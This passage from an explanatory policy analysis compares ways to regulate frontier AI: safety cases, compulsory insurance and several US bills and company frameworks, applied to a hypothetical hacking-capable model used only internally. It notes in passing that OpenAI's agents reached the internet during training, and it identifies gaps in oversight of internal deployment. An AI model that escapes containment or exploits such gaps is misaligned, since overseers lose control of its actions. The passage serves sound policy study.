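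Another option is to require a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain made these compulsory for offshore oil and gas platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988, and an operator cannot run a platform until the regulator accepts its case. An AI developer might claim that its model will not materially help anyone make a biological weapon. It could support this by showing that the model lacks the necessary knowledge even with its safeguards off, or that the safeguards withstand determined attackers. The regulator would look for gaps, such as testers who gave up too early, and could reject the argument.

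Safety cases suit a new technology because the developer can use whatever evidence is best at the time. But they can also become mere paperwork. After a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and crashed in 2006, killing 14 people, an official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A regulator would need staff who could challenge a frontier developer's reasoning and enough independence to refuse permission.

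Compulsory insurance would leave the decision to the developer but make it pay for more of the risk. American nuclear operators must buy private cover and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. Together these provide roughly $16 billion. Suppose a developer with only $1 billion of assets runs a model with a 1 per cent annual chance of causing $500 billion of damage. Its own expected loss is $10 million a year. If it had to insure itself for $16 billion, a fair premium would be about $160 million a year, and the insurer would have a reason to inspect its security. The public's expected loss would still be $5 billion a year. Insurers also have almost no data on AI catastrophes, so they might charge far too little or refuse cover, which would in effect let a private company ban the model.

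### A model that never leaves the company

Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model that can break into well-defended networks. The developer sells its older models but keeps this one for its own engineers, who use it to write code and run experiments for the next model.

Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department could demand the weights, test the model and fine the company for refusing, possibly as soon as training starts. The bill requires that a system be "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", and the company might argue that an internal tool is not, even though it helps build products sold across the country. The department could not stop the company from using the model internally, because the bill defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody.

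The Sanders–Casar bill would require the company to get permission before developing the model. Officials could later order the company to disconnect it from the internet or disable it. The bill would also ban possessing or funding systems with certain warning signs, including recursive self-improvement, according to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*. Amodei writes that models now produce most of the code at major AI companies. If that counts as recursive self-improvement, every leading developer might be breaking the law, and officials could choose whom to prosecute.

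The main test in OpenAI's blueprint would not take place, because the company is not releasing the model. But the blueprint also provides for periodic outside assessments that cover "highly capable internal deployments", and CAISI would receive the findings. CAISI could warn other agencies, but no one would gain the power to halt the work.

Anthropic's framework would require the company to discuss the model in its risk reports, which an outside evaluator would review, if the model was substantially riskier than those on sale. It is unclear whether the agency could then restrict the model. The agency's powers concern models "as deployed", and it could argue that this includes internal use because the framework elsewhere refers to "internal model deployments". The company would reply that blocking deployment means keeping a model from customers. The reports are also due only every six months,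 so the engineers could use the model for months before a report mentioned it.

A law could instead require permission before a company first connects a new model to its own code and computers for real work. Testers would have a finished model to examine, and the company would not yet depend on it. But models can reach the internet during training, as OpenAI's agents did, so the law would also need containment rules that apply from the start of training.
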